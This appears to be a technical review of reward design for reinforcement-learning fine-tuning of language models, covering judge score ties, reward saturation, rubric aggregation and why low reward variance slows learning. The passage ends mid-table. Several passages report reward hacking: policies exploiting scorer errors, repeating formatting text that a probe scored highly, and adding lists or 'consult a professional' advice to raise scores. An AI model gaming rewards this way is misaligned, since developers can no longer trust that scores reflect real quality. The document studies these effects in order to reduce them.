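Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of the scores in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Most of their scorers are probes, small linear classifiers that read the hidden state of a frozen language model and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The reward is a weighted average of these probabilities. They also tested a generative judge, which writes out a verdict for each criterion. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each scorer and graded the results with GPT-4o. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

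| Scorer | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Mean score on policy's answers | Within-group spread | Final policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The larger probe was slightly better on the fixed answers but much worse as a reward. By step 800 it gave every sampled answer a score above 0.95. The spreads were measured on only eight groups of four answers per scorer, but the difference between 0.032 and 0.0005 is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

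The cause is less clear. Each scorer graded a policy that had trained on it for 800 steps, so the 8B probe may have been informative at first and become flat once the policy found text that the probe always scored highly. One answer from that policy repeated stray formatting text, and GPT-4o gave it zero. The probe's output is also a probability, so the values before the sigmoid may still have differed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a scorer can do well on stored answers and fail on a policy's own, but weaker evidence about reward models with unbounded scores. A wide spread was not enough for success either, since the generative judge had the widest spread of the three scorers and its policy still finished behind the 1.7B probe's.

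### Saturating the reward on purpose

Flat scores at the top can also protect against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a scorer's errors. The KL penalty is meant to limit this too. The risk grows as scores rise above those of the answers the reward model was trained on, so several methods reduce the benefit of raising an already high score.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a method by defining a good answer as one people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer with score r is good with probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. The ideal policy produces what the reference model would produce, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by the probability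 that the answer is good.

Training with a KL penalty of strength β has a known optimum, which multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/β). With β equal to 1, the two agree if

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

For other values of β, the same reward raises the chance of being good to the power 1/β.

Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw scores and β equal to 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.009. Few readers would notice a difference between them, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably detect one.

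Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid without the logarithm, so their reward is the estimated probability of beating a reference answer. The table compares the two transformations. The slope is how fast the reward rises as the raw score increases.

| r − r_ref | Sigmoid | Slope | Log-sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | −1.313 | 0.731 |
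| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid are both nearly flat for answers far better than the reference. The log-sigmoid stays steep for poor answers, so training concentrates on improving them. The sigmoid also flattens for very poor answers, so improving one slightly adds little reward.

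Subtracting the reference score is essential because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues found that applying the log-sigmoid without this step did worse than using raw scores. They set the reference for helpfulness at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to each prompt, and used the score of a stock refusal for harmlessness.

Policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates than those trained on raw rewards at every distance from the starting model. They relied less on two tricks that raised reward model scores, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Fewer of their scores were very high or very low.

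Saturation also helps when combining rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance of being good on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total because the second answer's high harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness. With log-sigmoid rewards, the sum corresponds to the probability of being good on both counts, which is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second.

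Fu and colleagues tested their sigmoid reward by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over the prompts. They compared each trained policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and corrected the win rates for answer length. The policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of comparisons, compared with 70.8% for the sigmoid reward and 47.6% for Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid. Rescaling rewards linearly by the lowest and highest scores seen so far gave 67.0%, even though this transformation has no flat top. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping rewards within limits, and less from the curve.

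The raw-score baseline also had a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate too. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops.

The sigmoid weakens the training signal among good answers. Its slope is about 38 times smaller for an answer five points above the reference than for one at the reference. With PPO or RLOO, prompts whose answers all score this high contribute little to the update, the KL penalty limits further movement, and prompts with weaker answers have more influence. This is useful if the reward model's distinctions among good answers are mostly error, but if they are accurate, it only slows learning, as low reward variance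 does in general.

GRPO removes much of this protection because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which turns even nearly equal rewards into full-sized advantages. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid had a smaller effect with GRPO than with PPO. They suggest that it helps mainly by making PPO's value model easier to train, and GRPO has no value model. The division by the spread may also contribute to the difference. A developer who wants saturation to restrain GRPO would have to turn that division off.

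Deliberate saturation is also reversible, because the reward model's raw scores still differ. As the policy improves, a developer can raise the reference score to bring the policy's answers back to the steep part of the curve. But if a judge gives two answers the same perfect score, no transformation of that score can separate them.

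## Scores that take only a few values

Two answers can also tie in the middle of the scale because the scorer has too few values to separate them. If a judge grades essays in whole points, two essays that would get 7.6 and 8.4 on a finer scale both get an 8. The policy then learns nothing from a difference that the judge could detect.

### How often two answers tie

If p(s) is the probability that an answer to a given prompt gets the score s, two independently sampled answers tie with probability

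Σ p(s)², summed over all possible scores

Suppose 20% of the answers score 7, 60% score 8 and 20% score 9. The tie probability is 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.44. Rounding a bell curve centred on 8 with a standard deviation of 0.6 gives about these percentages. If the judge graded the same answers in half points, the tie probability would fall to about 0.23. A pass/fail checker that passes 95% of the answers has a tie probability of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

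Ties can be common even when uniform groups are rare. With the scores of 7, 8 and 9, all eight answers in a group get the same score only 1.7% of the time, while the checker with the 95% pass rate gives a uniform group 66% of the time. More often, ties remove only part of the information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group in which six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs (53.6%) tie. GRPO gives each of the six best answers an advantage of 0.47, the next one −0.28 and the last one −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but not which of the six is best.

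### Judges use few of the numbers on offer

A finer scale helps less than might be expected from its number of points. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 answers in five formats, including pass/fail, 1 to 5 and 0 to 100. The 0 to 100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as the 1 to 5 scale. With pass/fail verdicts, two or more answers tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts.

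Scores cluster on particular numbers, and changing the range changes which numbers they cluster on. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge gave the maximum in 78.9% of its evaluations on a 5-point scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 58.5% of its scores were exactly 7.0, which is 80% of the way up the range. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6, which made up 32.9% of the scores.

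Gondara and colleagues found that the number of usable levels depended on the format and hardly at all on the judge, but that may not hold for harder material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the scores of two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. The larger Qwen3 model's scores clustered more, so a larger judge does not necessarily give finer scores.

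### Different verdicts with the same total

Many rubrics score each criterion as yes or no and add up the points. If criteria A and B have equal weight, an answer that passes only A and an answer that passes only B both score 0.5. If answers pass each criterion half the time, independently, two answers tie with probability 0.375. In a third of those ties, the two answers passed different criteria.

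Longer rubrics have more possible totals, but far fewer totals than patterns of verdicts. Ten equally weighted criteria allow 1,024 patterns and only 11 totals. Most of those totals may never appear within one group. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, received the same verdict for every answer in a group. If the verdicts on seven of the ten criteria don't vary within a group, the other three allow only four possible totals.

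Unequal weights, such as 1, 2 and 4, can give all eight patterns of three verdicts different totals. But the weights are supposed to reflect how much each criterion matters, so choosing them to avoid ties changes what the policy learns to do.

### What ties cost when a judge picks the best answer

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the harm done by tied scores on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and a reference score supplied with the data served as a proxy for true quality.

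GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and its scores tied in 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. Twenty equally used values would produce ties in 5% of independent pairs, so the small number of values cannot be the whole explanation. In addition, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Much of the scale separated prompts with good answers from prompts with poor ones, which left few values for the answers to any single prompt.

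The variation between prompts also made the judge look more useful than it was. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all the answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts, and only the within-prompt correlation matters for GRPO and RLOO. When Landesberg picked the answer the judge scored highest of the four, breaking ties at random, the improvement over a random choice was 21.0% of what a perfect choice would have achieved.

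GPT-5 could often tell the tied answers apart when it compared them directly. Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored separately and asked it which answer in each pair was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied although one answer had a higher reference score. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. The overall gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

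When Landesberg sorted the raw scores into 20 bins, the tie rate rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%, and selection still achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement. This does not show that coarse scores are harmless, because the raw scores already took only about 20 values. In a simulation with a fixed amount of judging noise, selection achieved 57.6% of the possible improvement with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5. Twenty levels therefore work nearly as well as continuous scores if the answers to each prompt spread over them, but GPT-5's scores did not spread that way.

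The result varies with the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and achieved 18.6%.

This study tests selection rather than training. Selection needs a single winner, so a tie at the top forces a random choice, whereas a training update can still use the differences among the other answers. The study's candidates also came from different models and system prompts, but the answers in a training group all come from one policy. A pilot that used four samples from a single model was closer to training. Its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, tied 69.4% of the pairs and achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement, but the pilot's 24 prompts are too few for a firm estimate.

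### What ties cost in training

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two test sets for each subject, so each change to the judging format gave 16 comparisons.

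One change replaced the true/false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven. The policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. On its own this is weak evidence, because 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads 23% of the time. These policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge.

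Zhang and colleagues checked ratings and true/false verdicts against labels from three stronger models. Ratings were more accurate than verdicts in three of four settings with the smaller judge, but less accurate in all four with GPT-OSS-20B, even though the policies gained more there. The finer rewards may have made up for the lower accuracy. The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating that is off by one point counts as 90% correct, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong.

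Another change was to have the judge check all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. The table gives the results for the science questions, with separate calls first and the single call second.

| Policy | Judge | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | ResearchQA score | RaR-Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.306 |
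| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.8% → 32.7% | 6.4% → 6.6% | 0.383 → 0.362 | 0.334 → 0.335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 28.9% → 35.9% | 4.3% → 7.6% | 0.557 → 0.562 | 0.522 → 0.521 |

The smaller judge produced most of the additional ties. When it checked all the criteria at once, it marked more of them as satisfied, especially in the early and middle parts of the rubric. These ties therefore came partly from leniency and partly from the small number of possible totals. On the medical questions, the same judge's share of uniform groups rose only from 7.3% to 8.3% for one policy and from 8.4% to 10.4% for the other.

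The damage to the trained policies was smaller than the tie rates suggest. Checking all the criteria together still gave the better policy in 6 of the 16 comparisons. In another experiment, the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave its verdicts without first writing a critique. For Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, the share of uniform groups, which give no ranking, rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques. The tie rates cover only the first 80 training steps of one run per setting, so they may not represent all of training. Even so, these results make it hard to predict a policy's final score from tie rates alone.

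### Getting finer scores from the judge

A language-model judge computes a probability for every possible score before it writes one. Suppose it gives the scores 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% for one answer, and 10%, 60% and 30% for another. If the judge writes the most likely score, both answers get an 8. Their expected scores, which are averages weighted by probability, are 7.8 and 8.2.

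Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this kind of average beat the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons on two benchmarks of human preferences. When GPT-4o graded answers one at a time on a 9-point scale, its most likely scores tied in 17% of the pairs on RewardBench, one of the benchmarks. The expected scores were 72% accurate on those pairs. With a 99-point scale, the tie rate for the most likely scores rose to 20%.

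Expected scores need no additional judge calls, but they require access to the judge's token probabilities. They also work less well when the judge reasons before it scores, because the reasoning leaves nearly all the probability on one score. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to 0–1, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039. Dropping the reasoning often improved accuracy, but the experiments used only one reasoning prompt per setting and did not train policies on the scores.

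*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) combines expected scores with a 100-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this reduced conflicts between separate scores and direct comparisons from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs. Part of the reduction follows from the definition of a conflict, which includes every pair whose scores tie when the direct comparison has a winner. Even breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts.

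Averaging several judgments works without access to token probabilities, as long as the judge's scores vary from one call to the next. When GPT-5 scored each answer once, two or more answers tied for the highest score on 99% of 500 sampled prompts. Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, which reduced this to 29%. Accuracy in choosing the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new distinctions did not help to find it. Judging again only when the top two scores were close achieved 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt, compared with 20 for the full method.

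Direct comparison removes more ties, but the number of judge calls grows quickly with the size of the group. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls for eight answers and 2,016 for 64, and twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders is often necessary, because Gondara and colleagues found that judges favoured one position, which differed from judge to judge. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two shortcuts from earlier work. For n answers, the number of comparisons is proportional to n if every answer is compared with one reference answer, and roughly proportional to n log n in a knockout tournament. It is unclear how much quality these shortcuts lose. The method proposed in *IRPM* uses preference pairs to train a judge that then scores answers one at a time.

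The large improvement that Landesberg found with isolated pairs did not carry over to complete groups. Choosing among four answers by having GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement, while choosing by separate scores achieved 26.2% with less than half as many tokens. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, pairwise comparison achieved 68.6% and separate scores achieved 79.8%.

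Comparisons also discard how much better one answer is than another. If there are no ties and the results are consistent, the eight answers in a group win 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 comparisons. Every prompt then gets the same list of scores, as in reward collapse. GRPO would turn these scores into advantages from −1.53 to 1.53 even if the eight answers were almost equally good.

### Getting finer scores from the rubric

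Other methods keep the yes/no verdicts but combine them differently. Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the questions they answered correctly. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer of quality z passes it with probability

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When z equals b, the chance of passing is 50%. The larger a is, the more sharply the criterion separates answers just above that quality from answers just below it. A small neural network predicts a and b from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, given a prior assumption that quality follows a normal distribution.

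An answer that passes only A can now get a different reward from one that passes only B, because the two verdicts provide different evidence about quality. Across 12 combinations of dataset and policy, the method reduced the share of tied pairs by 2% to 58% compared with adding up points. When Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average percentage of criteria satisfied by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is weak.

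A simpler method, POW3R, keeps the weighted sum but gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ. It achieved about half of the 1.7-point gain. DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its scores, averaged slightly fewer rubric points than ordinary GRPO (73.1 against 73.8).

Item response theory assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That is doubtful for a rubric that asks for both brevity and full detail, because an answer that does better on one will often do worse on the other. Weighting by discrimination can also override the rubric's priorities. A safety criterion that nearly every answer passes may separate the current answers poorly and still matter most. But the method can save money by showing which criteria are worth checking. With half of the criteria, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the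 full rubric.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of operations instead. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the totals. GDPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, divides by that reward's own standard deviation, and then adds the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

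In an example group of four answers, one passes only A, two pass only B and one passes neither. The GDPO column shows the values before the batch step.

| Answer passes | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| B only | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| neither | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO breaks the tie in favour of the answer that passes A because the verdicts on A are less evenly split. Their standard deviation is therefore smaller, and dividing by it makes the gap between passing and failing larger. This happens whether or not A is the more important criterion.

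GDPO still gives zero advantages for some uniform groups. With equal weights, this happens when two answers pass only A and a third passes only B. All three totals are 1, and the verdicts on B are the exact reverse of those on A, so the normalised rewards cancel. Liu and colleagues use this example but state incorrectly that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages. With three or more criteria, the normalised rewards need not cancel when the totals tie, though the remaining advantages can be small.

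GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In five runs training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO reached higher typical scores for both correctness and formatting. It also raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% over GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation improved correctness on the tool-use task as much as GDPO did, but the model failed to learn the required format.

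The rewards in these experiments came from rules, which produce fewer arbitrary mistakes than a judge does. If all eight answers deserve to pass a criterion and a judge fails one by mistake, normalising that criterion separately gives that answer a normalised score of −2.65 for the criterion. In ordinary GRPO, larger differences on the other criteria would reduce the effect of the mistake.

### The case for coarse scores

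A tie is the right result when two answers are equally good. If a judge happens to score them 0.79 and 0.81, GRPO turns that chance difference into full-sized advantages in a group of two. A coarser scale would give both 0.8 and leave the policy unchanged. In Landesberg's results, one tie-breaker was partly noise. Adding answer length as an input when recalibrating five judges' scores raised the share of the possible improvement achieved by an average of 2.6 points, but among pairs with different scores, agreement with the reference about which answer was better fell by 3.7 points.

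The developers of a 32-billion-parameter model for writing research reports first had their judge mark each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points. They dropped the middle grade because strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about "partially satisfied" than about the other two grades. They then counted partial success on a desirable criterion as failure, and partial presence of a fault as the full fault. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) instead recommends at least three grades per criterion, because a pass/fail verdict cannot show how far an answer is from the cutoff.

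Merging two grades hides disagreements between them but enlarges the effect of disagreements at the merged grade's boundary. If judges disagree about whether an answer fully or only partially satisfies a criterion, the disagreement changes the reward by half a point with three grades, but by a full point once partial success counts as failure. Two grades give a less noisy signal only if judges disagree much more often about partial versus no success than about partial versus full success.

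The available comparisons do not settle how many grades are best. Zhang and colleagues found that ratings did better than true/false verdicts mainly with the stronger judge, which suggests that extra grades help more when the judge can use them reliably. Gondara and colleagues compared scoring formats for a different use of judges, choosing which answers a model should imitate in supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 66 models on data selected with the five scoring formats. Selecting data with a judge worked better than choosing it at random, but they detected no difference between the formats.

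## Why low reward variance slows learning even when the ranking is right

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training very slow. Suppose it scores four answers 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506. These scores are enough to pick the best answer, but a policy-gradient update weights each answer by how far its score is from the average, which here is never more than 0.003. Reward variance measures how large these distances typically are.

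### Variance and accuracy

Let r be the score of a completion and V the average score over all the completions the policy could give to the prompt. The reward variance is the average of (r − V)². It also equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two independent completions:

variance = ½ · average of (r − r′)²

This follows from expanding the square into r² − 2rr′ + r′². The averages of r² and r′² are equal, and the average of rr′ is V² because the two completions are independent. The expected squared difference is therefore twice the average of r² minus twice V², which is twice the variance. For example, if a policy is equally likely to write answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the variance is 0.05 and the expected squared difference is 0.10.

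Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Dividing every score by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000. Replacing every score r with 1 − r reverses the order of every pair, so a model with perfect accuracy would then get every pair wrong, with the same variance as before.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If one completion in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0, the variance is only about 0.001, even though the reward model gives the two kinds of completion very different scores. Low variance can therefore mean that the gaps between scores are small, or that the policy rarely produces the completions that would score differently.

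### Why the gradient shrinks

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt approaches zero as the standard deviation of the prompt's scores does.

Each completion has a direction in which changing the model's parameters raises its log-probability fastest. The expected gradient is the average of score times direction. Subtracting V from every score does not change that average, so

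gradient = average of (r − V) · direction

The directions have limited length. A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. To make the chosen token more probable, the update moves the logits along a vector that has 1 for that token and 0 for the others, minus the current probabilities. This vector has length at most 2, and converting it into a change in the parameters multiplies its length by at most J, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. Summing over the L tokens of a completion gives a direction no longer than 2LJ.

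The gradient is then no longer than 2LJ times the average distance between a score and V. That average distance never exceeds the standard deviation σ, so

length of gradient ≤ 2LJ · σ

For scores between −1 and 1, the published bound is 6LJ · σ^(2/3). It is looser because its proof treats completions that score near the average separately from the rest. When σ is 0.01, the published bound is about 0.28LJ, compared with 0.02LJ from the short argument. Neither bound depends on V, so the gradient vanishes even if every likely answer is equally bad.

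Supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, because its gradient usually stays large while the target answer is improbable. Switching to PPO does not help, because its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy has changed little. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute little compared with the others.

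The 2023 paper also looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts on which the pretrained model's scores were low and almost equal. Reinforcement learning raised these scores much less than others. A higher learning rate, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning helped, because it made better answers more probable. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

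### From a small gradient to a long wait

A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that a low variance also rises slowly. Its growth rate is at most proportional to the variance raised to the power 4/3. The time needed to raise the expected score on any prompt by a fixed amount is therefore at least

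C / (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(1/3)

The average is for the initial policy. The constant C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the completion length and J. The same lower bound applies to the reward model's score and to the true reward. If the variance falls a thousandfold, the bound rises tenfold.

The bound is too loose to forecast how long a training run will take. Without a KL penalty, C contains 1/(8L²J²), and for completions of 512 tokens 8L² is already about 2.1 million. The bound is also only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, and learning at low variance can take longer than the formula requires. For a simplified kind of policy, the same paper derives a minimum that grows as the variance to the power −1/2, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises that minimum about 32-fold. In principle, J could grow during training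 and make up for low variance, but the paper's experiments suggest that it doesn't.

### A perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slow

That simplified policy, called tabular, has a separate logit for each complete answer to each prompt, so training on one answer does not generalize to similar answers. Two more theorems assume tabular policies, and all the theorems assume exact gradients, which are averaged over every possible answer rather than estimated from a few samples.

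Theorem 2 compares two reward models. The first ranks every pair correctly, but its scores all lie between 0 and 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. Its reward variance is at most 1/T², so the time to a fixed gain in true reward grows in proportion to T. The second gives a single good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the wrong order. It ranks only the pairs that include the good answer correctly, which are at most 2/n of all pairs if there are n possible answers, or 0.2% for a thousand answers. Yet with the second model, the policy reaches the same gain in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good answer, as long as the KL penalty is small enough.

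The full version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so at nearly every level some reward models lead to slow training and others to fast training. Accuracy is therefore not harmful in itself. The fast case is fast only by comparison, because any particular long text has a tiny probability p, and 1/p can be enormous. The slow reward model is easy to repair if it compresses scores equally on all prompts, since multiplying them by T restores the gaps. But a perfectly accurate model can give high scores only to answers the initial policy almost never produces, and multiplying the scores does not fix that.

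Theorem 3 uses this dependence on the policy. Suppose a prompt asks for a mathematical proof, and both induction and contradiction give good answers. Reward model A gives 1 to the proof by induction and −1 to everything else, while reward model B does the same for the proof by contradiction. A policy that often writes the induction proof and almost never the contradiction proof learns quickly from A and very slowly from B. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendency, so a leaderboard that ranks A and B in the same order for every policy must be wrong for one of these two.

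The result does not carry over to best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters in this method, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Malik and colleagues found a similar difference in practice. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 was a good guide to its best-of-N performance, while a high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results from RLHF.

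### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in for true human preference. They relabeled pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on the results. The models differed in the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy's own samples instead of from UltraFeedback.

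They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The scaling preserves the order of the answers to each prompt, so the model's accuracy is perfect.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own samples | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% own samples | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
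| 50% own samples | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% own samples | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% own samples | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These variances come from normalised scores. For each reward model, Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and scaled all 5,000 scores together to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total variance is therefore 1 for every model, and the table shows the share that lies between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about 26%. The other 74% lies between prompts, almost the same split that Landesberg found for GPT-5 as a judge.

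Razin and colleagues then trained the policy with RLOO, sampling two answers per prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the compressed model than with the less accurate models. Over the first couple of epochs, it even rose more with one of the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the true reward.

Across the six reward models, initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training (the proxy gain) after one epoch, and at 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score (the true gain). Accuracy correlated negatively with both gains, largely because the group included a perfectly accurate model built to make learning slow.

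The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks because the proxy gain and the variance are on the same scale. If two reward models changed the policy in exactly the same way, the proxy gain would usually be larger for the one with wider gaps between its scores for different answers. The true gain doesn't have this problem, but its link to variance was much weaker in the repetitions with Pythia-1B.

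| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The last column uses the average of a reward model's variance and accuracy, which predicted true gain better than variance alone in every setting. In the last setting, the variances of the five trained reward models ranged only from 0.685 to 0.755, so variance did little to distinguish them. Each correlation is based on only six reward models, one of them an artificial extreme, so none of the figures is precise.

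Razin and colleagues built the compressed model so that, on half of the prompts, its scores for different answers to the same prompt barely differ. The average variance of 0.111 therefore comes almost entirely from the other half, where it must be about 0.22, close to ArmoRM's. In effect, the policy learned from half of its prompts, which supports the claim that prompts with low variance are wasted. The setup is realistic, since a reward model may separate answers well on some topics and poorly on others. Razin and colleagues also varied the share of compressed prompts and the compression factor, and the trends did not change much.

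### High variance with the wrong ranking

A reward model with high variance moves the policy quickly, but possibly in the wrong direction. In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, with gains in normalised units.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Proxy gain, RLOO | True gain, RLOO | True gain, GRPO |
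|---|---|---|---|---|---|
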